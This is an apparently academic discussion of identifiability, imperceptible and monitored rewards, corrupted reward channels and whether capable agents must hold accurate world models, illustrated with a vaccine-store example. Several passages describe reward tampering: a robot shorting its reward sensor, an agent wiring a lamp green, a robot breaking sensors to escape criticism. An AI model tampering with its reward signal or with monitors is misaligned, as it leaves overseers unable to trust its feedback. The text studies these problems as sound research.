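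A variable is identifiable if enough observations would determine its value. In the clinic, lamp readings can identify the store's temperature but not whether the vials are genuine. Suppose the agent believes the vials are genuine with probability 0.9, independently of the temperature. The store is worth 100 if it is cold and the vials are genuine, and 0 otherwise. The agent's utility estimate is 72 before it checks the lamp and 87.7 after one green reading. If the store is cold, further readings raise the estimate to 90, where it stays. If 40% of the vials are counterfeit, the agent will overvalue cold stores by 30 points on average, however long it watches the lamp.

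This uncertainty can still affect what the agent should do. Suppose the agent is certain the store is cold and can replace the vials with certified ones at a cost of 5. Replacing them is worth 95 and keeping them is worth 90, so it should replace them. A second agent with a prior of 0.96 that the vials are genuine should keep them. Sharing more readings would not bring the two agents closer to agreement.

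If the store's temperature is correlated with whether the vials are genuine, the lamp provides some evidence about the vials, but not proof. Suppose careless suppliers both break refrigerators and sell fakes, so that the vials are genuine with probability 0.95 in a cold store and 0.70 in a warm one. A green lamp raises the probability that they are genuine from 0.90 to 0.944. More readings cannot raise it above 0.95, because "cold and genuine" and "cold and counterfeit" predict the same colours.

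Whether a variable is identifiable also depends on what the agent can do. If the clinic has a chemical test, genuineness is identifiable, but an agent that never uses the test will learn nothing about it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about learning from records of another agent's behaviour. If the records include rewards, two models that differ only in reward can be told apart if and only if the recorded policy reaches the case where they differ.

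### Values whose satisfaction nobody learns

People hold values of this kind without obvious confusion. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch a group's names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. The group would care a good deal whether the names were there, even though they might never find out if someone took the plaque off at the last minute.

Expected utility theory permits such a value because its conditions concern preferences among lotteries and don't require the agent to find out afterwards which outcome it got. Suppose a customer values the etched plaque at $1,000. One workshop charges $600 and does the job with probability 0.95, and another charges $400 and does it with probability 0.70. The expected gains are $350 and $300, so the customer should choose the more expensive workshop, even if the customer can never find out whether it did the job.

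Unlike with the counterfeit vials, the customer could check the names on the plaque by visiting the workshop before the launch. After the launch, the evidence is unobtainable, so nobody can settle a bet on the names or make payment depend on them. Wentworth points out that incentives break down in the same way whenever people can't tell, even in hindsight, what happened.

### Imperceptible rewards

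These cases create a problem for reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that the agent perceives its reward at every step. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents whose reward depends on a hidden state. Such agents can at best estimate their reward through an experiment, which may be costly. One example is a donor in Dominica who pays to save a life in Africa and usually doesn't see the result.

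Kosoy first shows that some of these problems are impossible to learn. An agent has two actions and always receives the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. The other hypothesis reverses these values. The initial state is worth 1/2. If the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely and discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, every policy has an expected total value of 5. An agent told at the start which hypothesis is true would get 9.5. The difference of 4.5 is the agent's regret, the amount it loses by not knowing its environment, and no policy can reduce it.

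The agent could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as in the earlier conversion of state-based utility into a function of history. Kosoy confirms that this preserves expected utility, but it does not preserve regret. The converted reward is 1/2 at every step, even for an agent that knows which hypothesis is true. Regret measured by the converted reward is therefore zero, so the problem looks solved even though the agent has learned nothing.

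She solves this by restricting which reward functions are allowed. She defines an instrumental state by the probability of every future observation, given each possible preceding sequence of actions and observations. Two hidden states that no policy could tell apart are therefore the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states and must be continuous and affine, which means that a mixture of two states is worth the corresponding average of their values. If a coin toss decides whether the vials are genuine, no experiment could distinguish that lottery from a single state with the same averaged probabilities for every sequence of observations. The lottery and the single state must therefore have the same value.

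Kosoy proves that these functions are exactly the ones an agent can estimate by experiment. For each of them there is a policy $\pi$ that eventually stops, whatever the environment $\mu$, and a bounded score $r$ for the resulting history, such that

$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}\,[\,r(h)\,].$$

Suppose the chemical test passes 99% of genuine vials and 5% of counterfeits. A score of 1.011 for a pass and −0.053 for a fail then averages 1 for genuine vials and 0 for counterfeits. Without the test, or anything else that differs between genuine and counterfeit vials, the two kinds are the same instrumental state, and every instrumental reward function must give them the same reward. Kosoy compares preferring genuine vials in that case to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists.

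The experiment estimates the reward for the state that existed when it began, and it may destroy that state. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent that values paperclips operates levers outside a closed box to shape scrap metal inside. Opening a shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins the metal's shape. The agent can learn which levers make paperclips if it opens the shutter occasionally, but it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to keep any paperclips.

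Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as the present state. For example, an agent might value vials whose seals it saw intact on arrival. If it forgets that part of its history, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. As with the functions of complete history that Dewey considered, any policy is optimal for some reward in this class, so we can predict little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that its reward belongs to the class.

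Her learning guarantee covers a simpler setting, in which the agent sees the full state but doesn't know what it means for the reward. A robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight, and it can see which metal each ball is made of. It doesn't know which metal is heavier until it runs an experiment. Kosoy shows that there is a policy for each discount factor $\gamma$ whose regret satisfies

$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{\text{regret}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}}+1)(D_{\text{RVO}}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \le C.$$

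Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment, $\tau$ measures how much an agent can lose by being in a bad state, the two dimensions $D$ measure the complexity of the possible reward functions, and $C$ is a constant. As the agent becomes more patient, $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the bound falls to zero. The policy samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, then pauses to run the experiment before sampling again. With perceived rewards, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root. At $\gamma = 0.999999$, ignoring the other factors, the square root is about 0.004 and the cube root is about 0.024, so learning from occasional experiments is slower.

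The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, a known rule that connects observable consequences to reward, an experiment of bounded expected length, and a true environment drawn from the agent's prior. It also requires that no mistake is irreversible, which rules out death. In the later discussion in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that might have to block a bullet with its own body. If every state after the robot's destruction produces the same blank observation, they are all one instrumental state, so the robot can't prefer a future in which the person survives to one in which the person dies. Kosoy notes that allowing unobservable rewards removes this difficulty, but the agent loses the learning guarantee.

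### Rewards that a monitor hides

Kosoy's agent estimates its reward by experiment. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related model in which the environment produces an ordinary reward at every step, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. One example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is still bad. The robot shouldn't treat a lack of feedback as approval, or conclude that breaking the sensors is a good way to avoid criticism.

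If the agent can eventually observe every reward, it can learn the best policy. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call a problem unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) instead defines a problem as solvable if some policy is best under every reward function the agent can't rule out. This test seems more useful, because a hidden reward doesn't matter if it could never change the best action. A problem is "hopeless" if every policy is best under some reward function that fits the evidence, for example when the agent never sees any reward.

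Agents often explore by assuming that anything untried may be excellent. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) warn in *Beyond Optimism* that this can fail when some rewards are unobservable. An optimistic agent may keep trying an action forever because it never observes a result that would lower its estimate. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm explores enough to find the observable rewards, then assumes the worst about the rest. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never observe where the third path led. After enough attempts, it settles for the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

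This rule gives the best guaranteed result, but it can be expensive. In a cold store, an agent with a 0.9 prior that the vials are genuine should pay up to 10 for certified replacements, while an agent that assumes the worst about every untested vial would pay up to 100. The algorithm also relies on a truthful monitor, which either reveals the real reward or shows nothing.

### Corrupted reward channels

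If the channel can report a false reward, the agent has a harder problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that stands in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

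$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can change the reward in a different way in each state. The agent sees which state it is in and what reward arrives, and it is judged by the true reward. Its regret over $t$ steps is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment.

Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$,

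$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi, s_0, t),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M, \cdot)$ is the regret in the worst environment of the class $\mathcal M$. No policy can do better than half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with its mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Suppose a robot can stay in the shower, where it observes 1, or in the kitchen, where it observes 0. If the channel is accurate, the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. In the mirror image, the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and the channel reverses both. Over $t$ steps, any policy's true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$. A robot that always stays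 in the shower gets no true reward in the mirror image, so its worst-case regret is $t$. A robot that tosses a coin at each step has an average regret of $t/2$ in either environment, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every possible corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore assume that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are common.

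These restrictions are not enough. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If none is corrupt, the last state is the best. But if the first and last are both corrupt, their true rewards may be swapped without changing the observations. An agent that settles in the last state then gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step. This happens to an agent that maximizes observed reward, and also to a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. For almost any prior, the Bayesian agent ends up preferring a state that is the worst one in another environment with the same observations. This is again a worst-case result, and the Bayesian agent may do well on average if corruption is as rare as its prior implies.

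### Learning about one state from another

The difficulty arises because, in standard reinforcement learning, an agent gets information about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, all of the robot's evidence about the shower's reward comes through a corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in state $s$ receive information about the reward of another state $s'$. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

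Suppose that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the information is about, and that at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote, which gives the true reward because at most $q$ of the reports can be false and the true ones all agree. Once the Bayesian agent has learned the rewards, its average regret per step falls to zero.

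A case with two states, at most one of them corrupt, shows the difference. A decoupled agent is told in each state that the first state is worth 0 and the second 1. This must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be false. A standard agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only the possibility that the true rewards are 1 and 0, because that would require two errors. If the decoupled agent's two reports had conflicted, it could not have told which to believe. With three reports, a majority would always settle the matter.

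The result holds only if the errors are tied to places. The vote would fail if a supervisor made the same mistake everywhere, perhaps because she could see only part of the state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result applies again if every state might be corrupt in a consistent way. They think stories about many situations, or careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory, could plausibly meet their conditions.

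They are less confident about agents that infer a reward function from a person's actions, because these actions mostly give information about nearby states. In their example, the agent always sees a person acting as if to stay in a certain state, but she leaves it half the time. She may want to stay and succeed only half the time, or she may be trying to leave and succeed half the time, while the agent misperceives her actions there. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it will stay in that state forever, which may be the opposite of what she wants.

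An agent without decoupled feedback can limit its losses by quantilizing, which means choosing at random among the states with high observed reward instead of going to the one with the highest. Under the same restrictions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. It still doesn't know which states are corrupt, but it is unlikely to pick one of them.

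*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) describes this result as sublinear regret, which would mean the average loss per step falls to zero. But the 2017 theorem only bounds the average by a constant, so the total loss can grow in proportion to time.

Mancuso and colleagues propose a different restriction that makes learning possible without decoupled feedback. They assume that true reward changes gradually between similar states, while corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. In one of their grid worlds, a corrupt cell gives a reward of 11 next to cells that give 6 and 7. An ordinary learning agent went to the corrupt cells and averaged an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. An agent that detected the spikes averaged 64 for both observed and true reward, which is the best possible true reward. It needed about 57,000 episodes to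 learn this, compared with 31,000 for an agent that was shown the true rewards.

The designer has to supply the measure of similarity, and the method can't detect corruption that varies smoothly. The method excludes the mirror-image environment by assuming that corrupt states stand out. Assuming gradual change would not exclude it, because the mirror image of a gradual reward function is just as gradual. The corrupt-reward model later became the basis of REALab, a framework for testing how agents deal with tampering, according to Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering.

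### Sceptical hypotheses

The philosophers' brain in a vat is an extreme case of hypotheses with the same predictions. A brain connected to a computer that perfectly and permanently imitates the signals of an ordinary life would have the same experiences as a person in the world, so no observation could change the odds between the two hypotheses. A person's confidence that they live in the ordinary world must then come from their prior.

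One option is a prior that favours simplicity, such as the rule in Hibbard's design that halves a program's weight for every extra bit. A program for the vat has to produce an ordinary-looking world and also describe the apparatus around it, so it is plausibly longer than a program for the ordinary world alone. If it is 100 bits longer, the prior odds against it are about $10^{30}$ to 1. But a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the vat has the shorter description, and no observation could show which language was the right choice.

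The prior often matters less for decisions than for beliefs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of the vat, and let $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{vat}}$ be the gain in utility from choosing one action over another under each hypothesis. The expected gain is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta_{\text{real}} + \varepsilon\,\Delta_{\text{vat}}.$$

If an agent values real vaccines and real money, and its actions in the vat affect neither, then $\Delta_{\text{vat}}$ is zero and the agent should act as if the world is real, even if it thinks the vat is more likely. But if utility is unbounded and the stakes in the vat are enormous, they can outweigh the stakes in the clinic even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

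Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is about what to choose rather than what to believe. The machine would give a person any experiences she wanted, and while inside she would think they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely to have the experience of it. Like the customer with the plaque, a person offered the machine knows when she chooses whether she is about to enter it, although she will be unable to check afterwards.

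The conditions of expected utility theory allow a preference between outcomes that feel the same, so they allow her to refuse the machine even if nothing she experiences afterwards would be any different. Anyone who calls her refusal irrational needs a further premise, such as that only experiences can make a life go better. People who accept this premise often explain the refusal as fear that the machine will break down, or as attachment to the life one already has. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine, and many chose to stay. This suggests that familiarity accounts for part of the usual refusal. It doesn't show that people are mistaken to care about reality, and someone who chose to stay might be reluctant to lose the only life she had known.

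Kosoy's restriction would also rule out refusing the machine. A real life and a perfect imitation with the same future observations are the same instrumental state, so an agent with an instrumental reward function must value them equally and would enter the machine for any payment, however small. An agent whose reward also depends on its history could refuse, like Alice in the earlier virtual-reality example. But Kosoy adopted the restriction to make learning possible, not as a standard of rationality. A person who refuses the machine has a consistent preference, but she can't learn from later experience whether she has satisfied it, so she has to rely on what she believes when she chooses.

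## Whether success requires an accurate world model

Several earlier examples involved agents with wrong models, such as the one whose model predicted that wiring the lamp would cool the store. One could argue that such agents would not last. Vaccines would spoil, the developers would replace the program, and eventually only programs with accurate models would remain. If so, any agent that kept succeeding would have an accurate model, and we would not need to assume accuracy separately.

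A theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 supports this less than its usual summary suggests. The summary is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator chooses its actions as a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. For example, if repairs to the vaccine store were cheap enough, a program that always ordered one would be a perfect regulator without any model of the lamp.

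Standard results about planning show that an agent can act optimally by tracking a belief over hidden states, but they do not show that it must, as Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Since 2024, researchers have proved stronger theorems by requiring the agent to succeed in many situations instead of one.

### Reading a causal model from choices

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. In Levine's example, a thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. It then chills the room it used to warm, because it can't account for the change. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need to track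 what causes what.

The agent in the theorem makes one decision, possibly after seeing some of the variables. The experimenter can fix a variable's value, apply a function to it (such as flipping it), hide some of the agent's inputs, or choose at random between such interventions. The agent knows which intervention is in force but gets no practice in the changed environment. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that environment.

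If the agent has no regret under any of these interventions, its choices determine the causal diagram and the joint probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Both results hold for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable affects how widely outcomes vary but never their average, and so never affects which decision is best.

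The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Levine illustrates this with an agent choosing between two treatments, and the version below adds numbers. Treatment A cures patients who have a hidden trait, and treatment B cures patients who lack it. A cure is worth 1 and a failure 0. An earlier drug may affect the trait, and the agent sees neither the trait nor the patient's record.

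Suppose the experimenter gives every patient the earlier drug and the agent chooses A. This shows only that it acts as if the trait is more likely than not. To find the probability $p$, the experimenter mixes in a second intervention. With probability $q$ the patient gets the drug as before, and with probability $1-q$ the experimenter removes the trait directly. A now cures with probability $qp$ and B with probability $1-qp$, so an optimal agent switches where

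$$qp = 1 - qp, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the agent switches at $q$ = 0.625, then $p$ = 0.8. If the agent starts by choosing B, the experimenter mixes in patients who are certain to have the trait, and a similar equation gives $p = 1 - 1/(2q)$.

| Patients | First choice | Switch at $q$ | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All given the earlier drug | A | 0.625 | 0.8 |
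| None given the earlier drug | B | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Left as they are | A | 0.833 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that the drug causes the trait. If the trait led people to take the drug, giving or withholding it would not change the trait's probability. The third row shows that 60% of patients normally take the drug, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The three switch points are therefore enough to recover a complete model of two variables that the agent never observes.

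The experimenter can estimate $p$ less precisely if the agent has some regret. An agent that can lose up to 0.1 might switch in the first case anywhere between $q$ = 0.56 and $q$ = 0.69, and the estimate of $p$ would fall between 0.73 and 0.89.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret under these interventions. But an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strongly its training rewards success. Records of which patients took the drug and had the trait usually fit either direction of causation. An agent trained only on these records could do well with similar patients and still fail when someone changed who received the drug.

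### Goals with several steps

The second theorem concerns agents that handle many goals in one unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

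The method again depends on an either-or choice. Suppose restarting a stalled compressor works with probability 0.7, and the experimenter wants to infer this number from the agent's behaviour. The agent must try to restart the compressor ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two targets, "at most $r$ successes" or "more than $r$ successes". When $r$ is 6, an optimal agent picks "more than 6", which has probability 0.65. When $r$ is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has probability 0.62. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the median number of successes is 7, so the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the same method narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704.

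For agents that sometimes fail, Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability $\hat P$ of any transition satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $n$ is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For the compressor, it is 0.07 if $n$ is 100 and $\delta$ is 0.1. If $n$ is 10,000, it is 0.02 even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success.

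Rare events are an exception. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, an agent with $n$ = 1,000 and $\delta$ = 0.1 has an error bound of 0.0015, which is larger than the fault's probability of 0.001. Such an agent could be competent at every goal within its range even if its world model omitted the fault.

The result also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

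A version of the method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's bound useless. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, as long as the agent did well on average.

Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent that can predict the next values of the compressor and the temperature together can plan for any goal without knowing whether one affects the other within the same time step. It would need to know this if someone might intervene on the compressor alone.

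### Limits of the two theorems

Neither theorem applies directly to the vaccine store. The first assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its utility, but a repair changes them. The second assumes that the agent sees the full state, but the maintenance program sees only a lamp. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that change the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a more recent paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. Mediation is the technical term for a decision changing the variables that determine utility.

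The theorems also leave open how the agent represents its model. They establish that an experimenter could reconstruct the environment from the agent's policy. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would allow this reconstruction, although no entry in it stands for "cold". Richens and colleagues likewise say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Hibbard's design, in which the agent matches a specification to a variable in its model, needs the variable to exist in a form the agent can find, which competence alone doesn't guarantee.

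Both methods require the experimenter to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and these theorems derive a model from a policy and a goal. Levine adds that recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour is impossible without further assumptions, because many pairs of goal and model fit the same behaviour.

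In the treatment example, one agent wants to cure patients and correctly believes that A works on those with the trait. Another wants patients to stay ill and wrongly believes that A works on those without it. Both switch treatments at the same points under every intervention, so no experiment of this kind could tell them apart. The theorem excludes the second agent by assuming that cures are worth 1. The clinic's misled agent raises the same problem, because an agent that valued the lamp would also wire it.

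Some older theorems derive both beliefs and utilities from behaviour. The best known, L. J. Savage's, assumes that the agent's preferences meet demanding conditions of rationality. The beliefs it derives explain the agent's choices but may be false. Richens and colleagues observe that one might even assign a model and a utility function to an agent that acts at random and needs no knowledge of its surroundings. Their own method can recover an agent's subjective model if the experimenter assumes that the agent is competent according to that model rather than in the real environment.

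### Hidden states, random choices and single goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. When choices are partly random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate reconstruction. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem assumed, because goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

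Nayebi's approach is closer to the vaccine store example. The agent bets on what it would observe after a given series of actions, and its regret only has to be low on average. Suppose one outcome of every bet has a probability of at least 0.75. An agent with an average regret of 2% can then bet on the less likely outcome with an average probability of at most 3%. Its choices must therefore reflect accurate predictions, at least about which outcome is more likely.

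Such bets do not reveal the probabilities themselves. An agent that gives the lamp a 0.78 probability of being green bets the same way as one that gives it 0.95. Nayebi shows that the experimenter can recover these probabilities by offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with known odds, and seeing where it switches.

The agent also needs a memory. Suppose it has seen red, red and green without ordering a repair. If the store's condition does not change by itself, the probability of a cold store is now 0.11 and the next reading will be green with probability 0.19. If it instead saw red, ordered a repair and then saw green, the next reading will be green with probability 0.95. Both histories end with a green lamp, so an agent that stored only its last observation would have to bet the same way in both cases and would do badly in at least one.

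None of this guarantees that the agent's hidden variables match the real ones. The agent could predict the lamp perfectly and have no variable for whether the vials are counterfeit. Success can require the agent to make a distinction only if the tests depend on it, even when the agent could observe the difference. However, Nayebi proves that if two agents succeed at the same tests and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must translate into each other, at least for the histories in the tests.

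Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how little information about the environment a single goal requires. They consider a fully observable environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and assume no prior knowledge of its transition probabilities. Learning which policy is optimal for any one non-constant reward function then provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

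With $m$ actions and $n$ states, there are $m^n$ policies that assign one action to each state. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the optimal policy provides about 46 bits of information about the environment, while a full description needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore pursue one goal perfectly with a policy that reveals very little about its world.

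### Models that predict only value

Zhu notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On their account, a model only has to give the right answers when the agent uses it to calculate value. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal V$ a set of functions that assign values to states. A model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde P$ is value-equivalent to the environment if

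$$\tilde r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s') \;=\; r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s')$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every function $v$ in $\mathcal V$. Each side is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

Suppose the vaccine store will be at 3 °C tomorrow with probability 0.6, at 5 °C with probability 0.3, and warm otherwise. Either low temperature is worth 100, and a warm store is worth 0. A model that gives 5 °C a probability of 0.9 and never predicts 3 °C is badly wrong about the temperature, but it gives the correct expected value of 90. An agent could use it to make every repair decision correctly.

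If the clinic also wants to save electricity, a store at 5 °C might be worth 110. The true expected value is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 110 = 93, but the model gives 99, so an error that made no difference to the expected value under the first objective now does. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until, in the limit, only the true model remains.

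A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), requires only that a model give policies the same values they have in the environment. Many models can meet this requirement, even if it covers every policy. All of them are good enough for planning with the given reward, although they may leave out much of the environment.

This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the theorem is about agents that must succeed at many goals. For any transition, there is a goal whose best first action depends on that transition's probability. An agent whose model merged 3 °C and 5 °C would fail at the goal of reaching 3 °C.

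### Fitness and truth

Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) reached a more radical conclusion in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* by comparing two strategies for choosing between territories based on sensory signals. The "truth" strategy estimates the most probable state of each territory and picks the territory whose estimated state offers more fitness. The "fitness-only" strategy picks the territory with the higher expected fitness given the signal.

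Suppose the first territory is probably moderate, worth 50, but has a 40% chance of being barren and worth nothing. The second is probably poor, worth 40, but has a 45% chance of being rich and worth 100. The truth strategy compares 50 with 40 and chooses the first territory, which yields 30 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the second, which yields 67.

The theorem covers all possible fitness functions and all prior probabilities for states of the world. If an organism has $|X|$ possible perceptions, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy is at least

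$$\frac{|X| - 3}{|X| - 1}.$$

The formula gives one half for 5 perceptions and 98% for 100. For a lamp with two colours it gives a negative number, so the theorem is uninformative in that case. Hoffman and his co-authors take the result as support for the view that perception works like a computer's desktop, whose icons help the user without resembling the machine's inner workings.

The truth strategy in this contest is weak because it discards its uncertainty and acts on a single best guess, an approach Kaelbling and colleagues rejected for their robot. An organism that calculated expected fitness from its full belief about each territory would also get 30 and 67 and choose the second. The theorem therefore doesn't show that accurate beliefs are a handicap. But in a single fixed task, an organism that stored only the numbers 30 and 67, one for each signal, and had no beliefs about territories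 would do just as well and might need a smaller brain.

The advantage of such shortcuts depends on the task staying fixed. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that a person may want a stick as firewood at one time and as a weapon at another, though it looks the same both times. They simulated the evolution of organisms whose perception could not change with their goals, and found that accurate perception did better as the number of independent goals grew. Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's reasoning works only for organisms that respond to a single cue, and that an organism that has to combine several kinds of information to find out what is useful must first work out how things are.

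Other critics object to averaging over every possible fitness function, because most of these functions ignore how similar states are to each other. In real environments, a small change in the amount of water usually changes its effect on an animal only slightly, so perceptions that track fitness will often track quantity too. Another common objection is that the conclusion undermines itself, because people learned about evolution through their senses. Hoffman replies that the argument relies only on the abstract mathematics of selection, not on the truth of what biologists perceive.

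### An agent trained on green lamps

Hoffman's organisms and Richens and Everitt's agents both need to be right about the distinctions that affect their success. They differ mainly in how many distinctions their tasks test. An agent rewarded for green lamps therefore needs an accurate model of lamps, and how much else it needs to know depends on its training conditions.

Under the broad set of interventions in the 2024 theorem, such an agent would also have to know about temperature, because temperature affects the lamp's colour. It might predict the store's condition as well as any agent that valued cold vaccines, so its accurate variable for "cold" would not be evidence that it wanted the store to be cold. The agent could ignore whether the vials are genuine, because that has no effect on the lamp.

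Similarly, if developers reward an agent for cold stores and test it with tampered lamps, the agent has to understand the lamp. Suppose someone wires the lamp to show green and tells the agent about it. An agent that understands the wire will order a repair. The unaware agent from the earlier comparison will trust the green lamp and leave the store alone, which lowers its expected utility by 10. If 1% of the training clinics have wired lamps, this mistake lowers its average score by only 0.1. Developers who accept an average regret of 0.1 could end up with an agent that has never learned what the wire does.

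## What happens to the objective when the world model changes

An agent that keeps learning may revise its world model as well as its beliefs. A state-based utility function takes its inputs from that model, so a revision can change what the agent pursues even if the utility function stays the same. Some revisions only change how the agent stores the same beliefs, while others replace the states that the utility function refers to.

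### The same belief in a different code

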